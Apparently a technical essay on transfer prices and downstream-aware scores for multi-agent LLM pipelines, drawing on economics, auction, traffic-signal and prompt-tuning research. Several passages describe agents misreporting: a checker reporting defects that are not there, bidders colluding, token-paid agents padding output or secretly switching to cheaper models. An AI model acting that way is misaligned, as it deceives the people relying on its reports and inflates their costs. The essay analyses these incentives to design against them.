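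A competitive outside market changes the right transfer price because it changes what the firm gives up when it uses a part internally. Suppose the supplier can make 10 parts and sell any of them outside for 4. At a transfer price of 4, the selling division takes 3 parts, the supplier sells the other 7 outside, and the firm earns 29. At a price of 2, the selling division takes 4 and the firm earns 28, because the fourth part was worth more to outside buyers. Eden notes that Cook had made an exception for suppliers with spare capacity a year before Hirshleifer's article. In that case an internal order displaces no outside sale, so the right price is again marginal cost.

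The rule also fails when one division's output changes another's costs or demand, or when the outside market is thin. Eden considers such connections between divisions normal in multinational firms, so market prices are a second-best solution for them.

### A price for defects

A builder can apply the same rule to the drafter and checker. Suppose the drafter's score counts its own tokens plus a charge of p thousand tokens for each defect it leaves. It then minimises

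x + 16p/x

The slope is zero at x = 4√p, so the price determines how careful the drafter is:

| Price per defect (thousand tokens) | Drafter's tokens (thousands) | Defects left | Total for drafting and repairs (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.25 | 6 | 2.67 | 8.67 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The right price is 1 because the checker needs 1 thousand tokens to fix each additional defect. The price doesn't have to be exact, since the total is 4(√p + 1/√p) thousand tokens, and a price of 1/2 or 2 raises it by only 6%, to about 8.5 thousand. But a price of 1/16 or below has no effect, because the drafter still uses its minimum of 1 thousand tokens and the total stays at 17 thousand.

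A builder might arrive at the price of 2.25 by charging the drafter for all the tokens the checker uses. Suppose the checker also uses 5 thousand tokens on every batch to read its instructions and a style guide, however many defects it finds. With four defects, its total is 9 thousand tokens, or 2.25 thousand per defect. The drafter responds to this price by using 2 thousand more tokens, which saves only 1.33 thousand tokens of repairs and leaves the checker's overhead unchanged.

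Updating the price makes this worse. With the overhead spread over only 2.67 defects, the average cost per defect rises to about 2.9 thousand tokens, so the drafter spends even more and leaves fewer defects. If the builder keeps updating, the price settles at about 3.3 thousand. Drafting and repairs then take 9.4 thousand tokens instead of 8 thousand, plus the same overhead. A better method is to charge 1 thousand tokens per defect and add a flat fee of 5 thousand for using the checker. The flat fee doesn't change how carefully the drafter works, but it matters when deciding whether the batch needs a checker at all.

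The transfer price also has to cover harm that the checker doesn't prevent. Suppose the checker misses half the defects, and each one that reaches a user does as much harm as using 10 thousand tokens. The average defect is then equivalent to using 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 thousand tokens, but only 0.5 thousand of that is the checker's own token use. With the full harm included, the drafter should use about 9.4 thousand tokens.

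The checker should not set the price itself. If the drafter has no other checker to use, the checker's margin over its repair costs is 4(√p − 1/√p), which grows with the price p. At a price of 9, the drafter uses 12 thousand tokens to avoid the charge, and the total reaches 13.3 thousand. A checker that earns a margin on every defect it reports also has a reason to report defects that aren't there.

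### Why firms depart from the rule

In 2004, the Stanford Graduate School of Business pointed out that Hirshleifer's rule, the textbook answer for nearly half a century, leaves out taxes and the limits of what central management knows. In *Internal Pricing*, Baldenius (2008) treats this limited knowledge as the main obstacle inside a firm, because headquarters usually can't tell what one more unit of a particular product costs. Headquarters therefore picks a method, commonly based on reported costs, negotiation or outside market prices, and lets the divisions supply the numbers.

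Headquarters has trouble verifying actual costs, so reported costs are usually "standard" costs, which are estimates fixed in advance. The supplying division often writes or influences the estimate and has a reason to inflate it. If nobody can challenge the estimate, the supplier effectively sets its own price, and in the example it would report a cost of 6.

Negotiated transfer prices can also discourage worthwhile investment. Suppose the supplier could pay 3 for a machine that cuts its unit cost from 2 to 1. This would raise the firm's maximum profit from 16 to 20.25, so the machine is worth buying. But if the two divisions later negotiate a price that splits the profit equally, the supplier gains only half of the extra 4.25, or about 2.1, so it doesn't buy the machine. This is the hold-up problem, in which one party pays for an investment and the other can bargain for part of the return.

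The selling division faces the same problem if it can make the product worth 1 more per unit to customers. This improvement would also raise the firm's best possible profit by 4.25. For the numerical example, the methods compare as follows:

| How the firm sets the price | Firm's profit before any investment | Supplier's gain from cutting its cost | Selling division's gain from improving the product |
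|---|---|---|---|
| True marginal cost | 16 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Supplier's own cost report | 12 | 2.13 | 1.06 |
| Negotiation with an equal split | 16 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

Under true marginal-cost pricing, the supplier gains nothing from becoming more efficient because the price falls with its cost. A checker that receives exactly what it spends on repairs would have no reason to make them more efficiently. When the supplier reports its own cost, the selling division has the least reason to improve the product, because the supplier would see the improvement and raise its price from 6 to 6.5.

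Baldenius and colleagues find that negotiation often does better than unchecked cost reports. For example, if only the supplier invests, negotiation does better whenever the supplier gets at least half the gains and the buyer's marginal revenue is a straight line or bows inwards. Cost reports can do better if marginal revenue bows outwards strongly enough, because the supplier's markup then reduces output less. They can also do better if the buyer makes the important investments and headquarters can keep the supplier's report close to the truth.

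These results assume that the two managers know each other's costs and revenues while headquarters doesn't, an assumption Baldenius finds hard to justify. When he gives each manager private information, negotiations sometimes fail even though a trade would benefit the firm. Negotiation still often produces more profit than setting the price at standard cost. His general advice is to give more bargaining power to the division with more private information and more valuable opportunities to invest. A builder choosing who sets the price of a handoff between agents could ask which agent's owner has more of each.

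Market prices avoid much of the reporting. *External and Internal Pricing in Multidivisional Firms* (Baldenius and Reichelstein, 2006) cites surveys in which between 30% and 45% of firms use market prices. They work less well when the supplier is the only maker of the product, because the outside price then includes a monopoly margin. Many firms give their own divisions a discount, which ranged from 5% to 40% in one set of companies.

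If the supplier is working at full capacity, a suitable discount on internal sales raises the firm's profit by moving parts to the division that can use them best. If the supplier has spare capacity, the effect is uncertain, because it may raise its outside price to recover what it loses on internal sales. One manager at a chemical company complained that the supplying division wasn't looking for more outside customers, since winning them would have meant lowering the outside price, and the internal price would have fallen with it. The firm had therefore begun to lose outside business because of the internal score.

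### Sharing profits and reporting honestly

Firms can also weaken the incentive to fight over the price by tying each manager's pay partly to the whole firm's profit. *Negotiated Transfer Pricing and Divisional vs. Firm-Wide Performance Evaluation* (Anctil and Dutta, 1999) models two managers who negotiate a price and can each invest. Managers paid only on their own division's profit invest too little. Pay based only on the whole firm's profit can produce the right investments, but it exposes each manager to risks from the other division. Since the managers dislike risk, the best contract in the model bases pay on both divisional and firm-wide profit. For AI agents in training, the noise in a shared reward is a similar drawback.

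*Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) addresses dishonest reports from divisions. Headquarters asks each division for information and makes the decision that would be best if every report were true. If a division's report changes the decision, headquarters subtracts the reported loss to the other divisions from that division's profit. Otherwise, it judges the division on its own profit.

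Suppose two divisions want the same machine for a day. It is worth 7 to division A and 5 to division B. Headquarters gives it to whichever reports the higher value and charges that division the value the other reported. If both report honestly, A gets the machine, pays 5 for B's loss, and gains 2. If B claims 8 instead, it gets the machine but pays 7 for something worth 5 to it. A can't lower its charge by claiming less than 7, because the charge depends only on B's report. Each division therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports. The charge works much like a difference reward, except that headquarters calculates it from reports instead of rerunning the work.

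Divisions can defeat the scheme by colluding. If B agrees to report zero, A gets the machine free and can do the same for B later. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, tested how much this matters in an experiment with 198 students and university employees. Pairs of participants managed two divisions that competed for a fixed supply of resources. In this version of the scheme, each manager earned a share of their own division's actual profit plus the other division's reported profit.

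In one case, two equally productive managers would each earn 8.4 points if both told the truth and 10.2 if both exaggerated as much as possible. If only one exaggerated, the honest one would earn 10.8. Honesty was always the best individual choice, but the pair earned more by lying together. Without communication, 44% of reports were truthful. When the managers could chat anonymously before reporting, the share fell to 21.5%, and the average exaggeration more than tripled. A 10% chance of an audit brought exaggeration almost back to the level without chat.

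Headquarters did better with simple profit sharing, under which both managers earned a percentage of the firm's actual profit. Chat even helped, because the managers used it to coordinate their reports, and exaggerating by the same amount did not distort the allocation. This may help explain why, as Arnold and colleagues note, firms don't use the Groves scheme to pay managers. Profit sharing can weaken the incentive to work, but the participants only had to make reports, so the comparison somewhat favours profit sharing. Groves and Loeb also assumed that managers don't shirk. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* drops that assumption and finds that managers can still be induced to report honestly under a modified Groves scheme, at least without uncertainty, but generally not under profit sharing.

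### Agents that buy and sell unfinished work

In a pipeline of software agents, an auction can set the transfer price at every handoff. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, built a system in which agents bid for the right to work on a task. The winner does one step and sells the result to the next winner. It pays the second-highest bid but receives the highest bid from the next auction:

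profit = reward for this step + highest bid at the next step − second-highest bid at this step

The money comes from a reward for the finished task and passes back through resale prices to the agents that did the earlier steps. Chang and colleagues prove that if every agent bids the full expected value of letting it act, no agent gains by bidding differently, and the highest bidder is always the agent that should act next.

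The drafter and checker show why this could stop burden shifting. Suppose a finished batch is worth 30 thousand tokens. A checker that buys a draft with 16/x defects can pay up to 30 − 16/x. If several checkers compete, they bid close to that, and the drafter earns about 30 − 16/x − x, which is highest at x = 4. Each defect lowers the resale price by 1 thousand tokens, without anyone setting a tariff. This works only if the checkers can estimate the defects before they bid. If all drafts look alike to them, they will bid the same for each one, and the drafter will spend as little as possible.

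Too little competition can also produce the wrong winner. Suppose a job is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is 0. The second would have to pay 100 to outbid it, so neither has a reason to change its bid. The seller receives the winning bid of 100, which is far more than the job is worth to either agent. Chang and colleagues prevent this by giving every agent an exact copy. The copies compete until the top two bids are equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives.

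In one test, agents had to move a task through a chain of states to earn a reward at the end. Systems without copies of the agents failed to find the best route. In some versions, a lone agent could buy the work for almost nothing, and bids shrank towards zero at the start of the chain. The agents learned the best route fastest when they had copies and the seller received exactly what the buyer paid. The tasks were small simulations in which agents chose among a few fixed actions.

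An agent that competes with its own copy earns nothing, so copies raise the supplier's complaint about marginal-cost pricing again. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) argue that no owner would run an agent on those terms, let alone pay to copy it. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, instead tested markets of similar but not identical agents.

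The first experiment simulated a chain of translators. When only one agent could do each step, the market collapsed. A translator with no rival could buy the previous translator's work for almost nothing, so the earlier translator couldn't cover its costs and dropped out. That left other steps with a single buyer, and the failure spread back along the chain. Second-price auctions kept the sellers paid, but only because the platform covered the difference between what buyers paid and what sellers received. On a single handoff of a task worth $1, that difference was $0.88.

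This is the hold-up problem with a more drastic result. The earlier agent has already spent its money by the time it sells, and its only buyer can take nearly all the value. Adding competitors made the chain work again. With two agents per step, success still depended on how the agents learned to bid, but with four, every learning method worked.

Gemp and colleagues then used language models. For most tests they chose first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid and therefore bids somewhat less than the work is worth to it. In one test, agents with access to different collections of documents competed to add evidence for a question, and another agent sold the final answer:

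| System | Questions answered correctly | Cost per question (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| One agent, large model | 78.8% | 1.060 |
| Market of small-model agents, best bidding method | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| Market of small-model agents, other bidding method tested | 40.0% | 0.053 |

The best market performed nearly as well as the large model at about a tenth of the cost. But with a different bidding method, the market did worse than a single small agent, so an auction alone doesn't ensure good results. The bidders had also trained on the task, while the single agents were only prompted, so some of the improvement may come from training rather than prices.

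Every bidder also relied on a central assessor that scored how relevant each agent would be. The assessor accounts for nearly half the cost of the best market. On another set of questions, the market was right 85.0% of the time and the single small agent 84.8%. The trading agents alone cost less than half as much as the single agent, but with the assessor included, the market cost about eight times as much. The assessor is an overhead, like the checker's 5 thousand tokens. No bidder pays for it, so the agents' own accounts can show a profit even when the market as a whole is more expensive than the alternative.

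A third test used an auction to decide when to stop working on a mathematics problem. An agent that would submit the current answer unchanged bid against agents that could improve it. The auction solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 rounds of refinement per problem. A prompted controller solved 72.6% with 0.24 rounds, and always refining twice solved 71.8%. The extra work therefore went mainly to problems where it was likely to help, which is what a good transfer price should achieve. The test counted refinements but not the computation used by the assessor and the agents that checked each answer.

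Gemp and colleagues have not yet tested whether bidders would collude. Arnold and colleagues' results suggest that collusion could matter, since agents in a pipeline can often talk to each other.

### Negotiated compensation

Agents can also bargain over payments directly. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prompts language models to consider how their plans affect others, propose payments, and divide the reward afterwards using estimated Shapley values. In a simple example, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever, which lets another gain 10 by opening a door. A payment of 5.5 leaves each with 4.5, but any payment between 1 and 10 would make both better off than doing nothing, so cooperation doesn't depend on this particular split. Similarly, once divisions have agreed to trade, a negotiated transfer price mostly decides who gets the profit.

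In a larger test with a misleading local score built in, four agents fought a monster together. Attacking earned an agent 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attention earned 0.5, although the team needed all three. Agents that negotiated without the extra prompts rarely drew the monster's attention. At the easiest level, they drew it once across the recorded results, compared with 17 times under Shapley-Coop. Judging by the damage figures, Shapley-Coop teams dealt enough damage to win in eight of nine cases, while teams that only negotiated never did.

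The payments may not have caused this large difference. Under Shapley-Coop, the agents also had instructions to estimate what the whole team could earn and whether their actions would help or harm others. Those instructions might have worked just as well without payments, but Hua and colleagues don't report a version of the fight that tests this.

Agents in a simulated software company bargained over shares of the reward, and some of the results were doubtful. For one program, the chief technology officer received 25%, although the researchers measured its contribution at 5% to 12%. The programmer also received 25%, but its measured contribution was 31% to 47%. Hua and colleagues consider the gaps minor for most roles. Still, a good negotiator can get more than its work is worth, as can also happen when divisions negotiate prices. The agents settled these shares after finishing the program,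 so the shares could influence their work only if the agents anticipated them.

### Paying for tokens or for results

Suppose the builder hires the drafter from another company and pays for each token it uses. This is cost-based pricing with a supplier that controls its own costs. If the supplier makes a small profit on every token, it gains by using more. At x = 16, the batch takes 17 thousand tokens, the same as when the drafter used too few.

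Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, cite an argument by Yuheng Bu and Yueyuan Ma that payment by the token gives agents too little reason for effort the customer can't see. An agent may write more than it needs to, or secretly use a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson analyse an alternative in which the customer pays a share of the result's value, and the agent privately chooses both the model and the number of tokens. They don't test whether payment by the token causes the harm Bu and Ma describe.

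In their basic model, quality rises with the number of tokens x but levels off at a ceiling M:

quality = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here k measures how quickly quality approaches the ceiling. If the agent receives a share α of the value and pays c per token, its best token budget is

x = (1/k) ln(αMk/c)

The agent does no work if its share is below τ = c/(Mk). With a single model available, the customer keeps the most by offering a share of √τ. If τ is 0.04, the customer offers 20% and gets 80% of the highest possible quality. An agent that received the full value would deliver 96%. At the customer's preferred share, the agent always uses half the efficient number of tokens, just as the selling division in the first example ordered half the efficient number of parts. In both cases, someone keeps a margin on each unit of value, so the party choosing the quantity chooses less.

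The drafter likewise used too few tokens when it paid for all of them but received only a share of the batch's value. Giving it the full value in return for a fixed fee would correct this, but the drafter's owner would then owe the fee even if the batch failed.

A low share can also lead the agent to choose a weaker model. Sreenivas and Larson tested this with pairs of small open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, letting a learning algorithm choose the model and token budget. For one pair on the mathematics questions, their theory predicted a switch to the stronger model at a share of 37%, and the algorithm learned to switch at 41%. Most of the other learned switching points were within about 10% to 15% of the prediction. This is good evidence that a simple learner will respond to the contract much as the theory predicts, although the researchers chose many of the stronger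 models' prices so that a switching point would exist.

The customer in these experiments could measure quality without extra work because the benchmarks came with answers. A drafter's customer usually can't judge the draft until the checker has worked on it, so the contract should also cover the cost of evaluating the draft.

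## Local scores that include costs elsewhere

A transfer price requires someone to set the price and bill each stage for what it passes on. A builder can instead include the burden a stage puts on later stages in that stage's own score, so that it gains nothing by shifting the burden. Sometimes the builder can work out this score from the pipeline's layout. Otherwise, the builder can learn it by trying different outputs and measuring how well the later stages do with each.

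### Traffic lights that count the next queue

In some radio networks, messages hop from one radio to the next. Nearby radios interfere if they transmit at once, so a controller must keep choosing which ones may send. Tassiulas and Ephremides (1992), in *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput*, found a rule, backpressure, that keeps the queues from growing without limit whenever any rule could. It favours links with a long queue at the sending end and a short one at the receiving end. Wongpiromsarn, Uthaicharoenpong and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput*, adapted it to traffic lights, where engineers also call it max pressure.

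Suppose 10 cars on road A are waiting to enter road B, where 12 cars already wait at the next junction. On the crossing street, 6 cars on road C are waiting to enter road D, where 1 car waits. Only one street can have a green light at a time, and each green lets 3 cars through.

| Movement | Own queue | Next queue | Pressure (own minus next) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| C to D | 6 | 1 | 5 |

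A controller that scores only the junction's own queues gives the green to A, while one that uses pressure gives it to C. Road B already has enough cars for its next four greens, so sending three more there from A gets nobody out of the network sooner. Road D has only one car, so most of its next green would go unused unless C's cars arrive.

Squaring the queues, which gives long ones extra weight, shows why the difference between them matters. Moving n cars from a queue of a to a queue of b changes the sum of the squares by

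2n² − 2n(a − b)

The first term is the same for both movements, so the one with the higher pressure gives the better result. By this measure, releasing A's cars lowers A's burden by 51 but raises B's by 81, so the sum rises by 30 and the shift ratio is about 1.6. Releasing C's cars lowers the sum by 12.

Levin (2023), in *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing*, reviews the traffic research and outlines a proof based on the same sum of squares. In a version that Varaiya published in 2013, the pressure for cars going from road i to road j is

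wᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − Σₖ pⱼₖ xⱼₖ

Here xᵢⱼ is the number of cars on road i that will turn into road j, and pⱼₖ is the average share of cars on road j that continue to road k. The controller multiplies the pressure of each movement by the number of cars the movement can let through, then chooses the set of green lights with the highest total.

Each junction's score uses data only from the roads next to it. Delays further away still affect the score, because a jam lengthens the queue on the road behind it, and then the queue on the road behind that.

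### What the theorem promises

The theorem is about throughput and doesn't guarantee short waits. A demand is feasible if some plan for the lights could keep the average number of cars in the network bounded over time. Max pressure keeps that number bounded for every feasible demand, except possibly at the exact limit of what the network can carry. It needs no central controller or demand forecast. A fixed timetable could match its throughput, but only if the designer knew the demand.

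The usual proofs assume that demand and turning shares have stable averages, that switching the lights wastes no time, and that every road has room for any number of cars. The last assumption is the most troublesome in a city.

In *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control*, Gregoire, Qian and colleagues (2013) showed how the rule can fail without that last assumption. Suppose road B can hold only 12 cars and is full, while 20 cars wait on A. The pressure is 20 − 12 = 8, so A gets the green, but none of its cars can move. If C has 3 cars and D has 5, C's pressure is negative, so C's cars wait too, even though D has room for them. Both queues grow, and in the worst case the network locks up.

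Their remedy rescales pressure so that it is 0 on every empty road and 1 on every full road. No queue can then have a higher pressure than a full road ahead of it. With a suitable rule for ties, some car always moves if any car can. Gregoire and colleagues did not prove that this version keeps the maximum throughput, but Levin cites later controllers with such a proof for roads of limited length.

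Levin also lists 17 comparisons in realistic simulations, of which 14 found some improvement from max pressure. All eight studies that compared it only with fixed timetables found an improvement, but only three of the five that included actuated signals, which respond to waiting cars, did. However, *Distributed Traffic Signal Control via Coordinated Maximum Pressure-plus-Penalty* (2024) argues that optimising pressure separately at each junction can miss wider effects on the network.

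A builder could use the same rule to stop coding agents from flooding their reviewers. If 10 changes are ready to submit and 12 already await review, the agents would hold the 10 and do other work. But pressure counts items, and the theorem assumes that a car needs the same room at the next junction whatever happened at the last one. Drafts don't fit that assumption, because a batch with 16 defects counts the same as a batch with 4 but takes the checker more work to repair. Measuring the checker's queue in tokens of repair work would solve this, but someone would first have to predict the repairs from the draft.

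### Learning the score from later results

Optimas, the tuning method described earlier, learns to make such predictions. For each component it tunes, Wu and colleagues train a local reward in four steps:

1. They run the pipeline up to that component and record the input it receives.
2. They sample two different outputs from the component, for example by making its choices more random.
3. They run the later stages on each output and average the scores of the final results.
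4. They train a language model to give a higher local reward to the output that led to the better average.

The training minimises −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards for the better and worse outputs, and σ converts their difference into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.13 when r⁺ is higher by 2.

The aim is to meet the alignment condition from the first section, so that an output with a higher local reward never leads to a worse final score on average.

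The builder could have the drafter write one draft with 2 thousand tokens and another with 4 thousand, then run the checker on both. The totals would be 10 thousand and 8 thousand tokens, so the second draft should get the higher reward. This works only if the final score subtracts for token use, which the scores in the Optimas experiments did not. The local reward also depends only on the component's input and output. It could learn to predict the checker's repairs from the draft's text, but the builder would have to add the drafter's token use from the logs.

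A local reward can become wrong when another component changes. Suppose a new checker uses 500 tokens to fix each defect. The total is now x + 8/x thousand tokens, and the drafter's best budget falls from 4,000 tokens to about 2,800. A reward trained with the old checker would still favour 4,000. Wu and colleagues therefore collect a small batch of new pairs after each accepted change and continue training the local rewards on these and some of the old pairs, which takes much less work than starting again.

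They tested Optimas on five systems and compared it with other tuning methods:

| Task (scores out of 100) | Before tuning | Best other tuning method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a shopper's next item | 21.21 | 21.89 | 24.24 |
| Medical questions | 57.46 | 67.93 | 69.13 |
| Biomedical search | 40.73 | 41.40 | 50.54 |
| Questions that need several facts | 33.80 | 44.90 | 50.48 |
| Writing code | 36.67 | 35.71 | 38.92 |

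Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best alternative. For shopping, however, they compare against the untuned system instead of the tuned one, which scored higher. For code, they compare against a tuning method that did worse than no tuning. With the strongest alternative in each row, the average gain is about 10.6%. Some of the tests were also small. The improvement in shopping predictions over the untuned system is about three more correct answers out of 99.

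The local rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average, from 65% on the medical questions to 91% on code. GPT-4o, an older language model, ranked 49.5% correctly, which is no better than chance, even with 20 examples in its prompt. A builder who asks a model whether a stage's output "looks good" may therefore learn little about how that output will affect the final result. Optimas also checks the whole pipeline before accepting a change, because even the trained rewards misranked about one pair in five.

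A learned reward also reproduces the quirks of the final score. On questions that need several facts, the final score measured word overlap with a reference answer, so extra words lowered it. The local reward came to give higher values to short outputs, and the tuned prompt limited their length. The local reward would also have omitted any burden on readers that the final score didn't measure.

### A guarantee for one change at a time

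Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Optimas reaches a configuration that no change to a single component can improve. If l is the average final score, v* the configuration it reaches and v*₋ₖ the settings of every component except k, then for every component k and every alternative setting vₖ,

l(v*) ≥ l(vₖ, v*₋ₖ)

The proof assumes that each component has exactly one best setting for any given settings of the others. It also assumes that the local rewards are perfectly aligned, but their ranking accuracy is only 78%.

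Even if the assumptions hold, reaching a better configuration may require changing two components together, as when the drafter and checker both use an old file format. Difference rewards have the same limitation.

### Scoring a prompt by its effect on other agents

Optimas needs a way to score the final result, and in these experiments that meant having correct answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, present a method for tuning the prompts in a team of agents without them. A language model acting as evaluator compares the outputs produced with a new prompt and with the old one. The new prompt's score is

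0.4 × local + 0.4 × successors + 0.2 × final

"Local" is the share of tasks on which the agent's own output improved, "successors" is the average share of the next agents' outputs that improved, and "final" is the share of tasks on which the team's final output improved.

Suppose one prompt improves the agent's own output on 9 tasks out of 10, the next agent's on 4 and the final output on 5, and scores 0.62. Another prompt improves the same three outputs on 6, 7 and 6 tasks and scores 0.64. The first prompt would rank higher on a purely local score, but MASPO would select the second.

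This score reduces the reward for burden shifting but doesn't remove it. A prompt that improves the agent's own output on all 10 tasks, but improves the successor's output on only 2 and the final output on only 2, would score 0.52. MASPO treats 0.5 as neutral when it compares older candidates with the current best prompt.

MASPO also collects the tasks on which an agent's output improved but the next agent's output or the final output did not. It shows up to three of these tasks to the model that writes new prompts, so that the next attempt can address the failure. The method tunes the agents in pipeline order and goes through the sequence three times, so no agent adapts fully to other agents that are about to change. Each time it returns to an agent, it discards the old scores of that agent's candidate prompts and scores the prompts again. The top-ranked candidates overlapped by only 0.63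 on average from one round to the next, where 1 would mean no change, so many of the old scores were out of date.

Wang and colleagues tested MASPO on a sequence of four agents, in which two solvers alternated with two reviewers. All four used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 65.31% to 70.39%, while the best competing prompt optimiser reached 66.56%. The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the method:

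| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.39% |
| Without the collected failures | 69.68% |
| Without re-scoring old candidates | 68.53% |
| Scoring each agent only on its own output | 67.77% |
| Qwen3-8B as prompt writer and evaluator, instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.70% |

About half of the 5-point gain therefore remains when each agent's score doesn't account for the others, probably because MASPO also searches more widely for good prompts. The other half depends on scoring effects further down the pipeline, and much of it comes from one benchmark, GPQA, where accuracy was 58.08% with the full score and 51.01% with the local one.

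The evidence for including successors is stronger than the evidence for these particular weights. Wang and colleagues tried 11 combinations of weights, with averages from 68.25% to 70.39%. They published the highest-scoring one, so part of its lead may be luck, but even the lowest did slightly better than the purely local score.

### Adding the cost of each model

MASPO has no term for tokens. In later tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, it raised a team's average score from 68.17 to 69.79 but also made the team 13% more expensive to run. Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, report those tests and extend the method to include costs. Their system, UniMASO, chooses a model for each agent along with its prompt. It pursues a candidate only if

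U × (new cost ÷ current cost)^(−0.2) > 0.5

where U combines the local, successor and final scores. The costs cover the tokens of every agent in the team, weighted by the price of the model that uses them. A candidate that doubles the total cost needs a U above 0.57, while one that halves it needs only 0.44. If the drafter cut its budget from 4 thousand tokens to 2 thousand, the total would rise from 8 thousand to 10 thousand. The cut would therefore need a U above 0.52, even though the drafter's own use had halved.

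With a central agent coordinating the team, UniMASO averaged 70.40 on five benchmarks and cost 85.2% less to run than MASPO with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every role, which averaged 69.79. The saving is large partly because MASPO used an expensive model throughout. A single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with a tuned prompt cost about as much as UniMASO and scored 68.25, about 2 points lower. UniMASO cut costs in all five team structures tested and lowered the average score slightly in one.

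The ablations suggest the cost term helped. Without cost-aware search, the team scored 69.42 and cost twice as much. Choosing all the prompts first and the models afterwards also doubled the cost and lowered the score to 66.39, perhaps because the prompts suited models the agents no longer used. Leaving out the step that coordinates changes between agents barely affected the cost but lowered the score to 68.49.

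The best strength for the cost term is less certain. Every exponent that Cai and colleagues tried lowered the team's cost, by 19% to 49% compared with no cost term. But strengthening the term from 0.2 to 0.5 raised the cost by more than half, when one would expect a fall. The search results probably vary a good deal from run to run, so 0.2 may not be the best value elsewhere.

### What each score needs and when it goes out of date

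| Method | What the builder must observe | What can make the score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Max pressure | Nearby queues, how many cars each green can pass and, in Varaiya's version, turning shares | Full roads, or queues that don't reflect the work waiting in them |
| Optimas | Final scores after running the later stages on pairs of outputs | A change to any component that affects the later results |
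| MASPO | The outputs of the agent, its successors and the whole team | Changes to other agents' prompts, or a poor evaluator |
| UniMASO | The same outputs, plus every agent's tokens and model prices | Changes to prompts, models or prices |

Max pressure is the easiest to keep current because the controller recalculates it from the latest queues. It needs no training, but it works only where queue length is a good measure of later costs. Optimas can handle differences in quality that queue length doesn't reflect, and once trained, its local reward can score a new output without running the later stages. However, that reward is a prediction based on how those stages behaved in the past.

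MASPO and UniMASO rerun the affected agents for each candidate prompt, so the evaluator can compare actual later outputs. This is easier than predicting later results from a single stage's output, which GPT-4o failed to do. Without correct answers to check against, the evaluator may still favour a final output that is persuasive but wrong.

Any upgrade can make these scores out of date, including an upgrade that improves a component on its own test but harms the next stage. To check a learned reward, a builder can sample a few new pairs of outputs, run the current later stages on them, and count how often the reward is still higher for the better output. If that rate has fallen towards 50%, the reward is little better than chance and needs retraining before anyone uses it to tune the stage again.

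## Measuring cost across the whole pipeline

A score that predicts costs elsewhere can be wrong, and many pipelines have no such score, but builders can still measure the whole pipeline to find out whether a stage's gain saved anything overall. Life cycle assessment offers three tools for this. Analysts set a system boundary, which lists the processes whose costs they count, and choose a functional unit, the amount of useful service to which they relate every cost. They also record different kinds of cost separately. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* that machine learning needs this approach because the usual figures cover one training run or one answer and can miss how a saving at one stage affects another.

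### Where to draw the boundary

Cutting the drafter's budget from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 halves the total if only the drafter is counted. If the checker is counted too, the total rises from 8,000 to 10,000. Neither count includes the work of the person who approves the finished batch or of anyone who has to correct a document a month later.

Human work can account for most of the cost. *ACEM* (2026) presents a cost model for software written by agents, with a worked example based on assumed figures. In the example, the whole task costs about $153, with about $35 going to the language model and the rest to human review and rework. Halving the language model bill would save about $18, but a 15% rise in the cost of review and rework would cancel that saving.

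The measurement boundary should also include whoever provides the first stage's input. Someone who writes a shorter task description saves a little time, but *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) finds that cutting a full specification to a plain prose description raised a coding agent's token use by 29.7%.

ISO 14040 lets analysts leave out flows that would not significantly change the conclusion. When comparing two drafters, they can therefore leave out any cost that is the same for both, such as the tokens the checker uses to read its style guide. They should not leave out human review just because nobody logs it. The comparison must also use the same boundaries for both systems. Fernandez and colleagues note that estimates of language models' water use differ by orders of magnitude, partly because only some include water used away from the data centre.

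### Cost per accepted task

ISO 14040 illustrates the functional unit by comparing what paper towels and a hot-air dryer each need to dry the same number of hands. For a pipeline, a suitable unit is one accepted task. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (2025) instead uses one token, generated to a set standard of speed and quality. That suits a comparison of hardware, but it would hide a shift of burden from drafter to checker, because the burden per token could stay the same while the checker wrote twice as many tokens.

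Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, provide figures that show how much the unit matters. They gave 135 programming tasks to a single call to Claude Opus 5.5 and to a pipeline in which a planner, a coder and a reviewer made one call each. In one version of the pipeline, all three used Opus. In a mixed version, the planner and reviewer used Claude Haiku 5.5, whose tokens cost one fortieth as much. Each set-up attempted every task three times. The costs below, calculated from their results, are relative to the single Opus call:

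| Set-up | Cost per call | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved attempt | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Opus call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 93.8% |
| Pipeline, all Opus | 1.07 | 3.22 | 3.27 | 92.3% |
| Pipeline, mixed | 0.42 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 85.7% |
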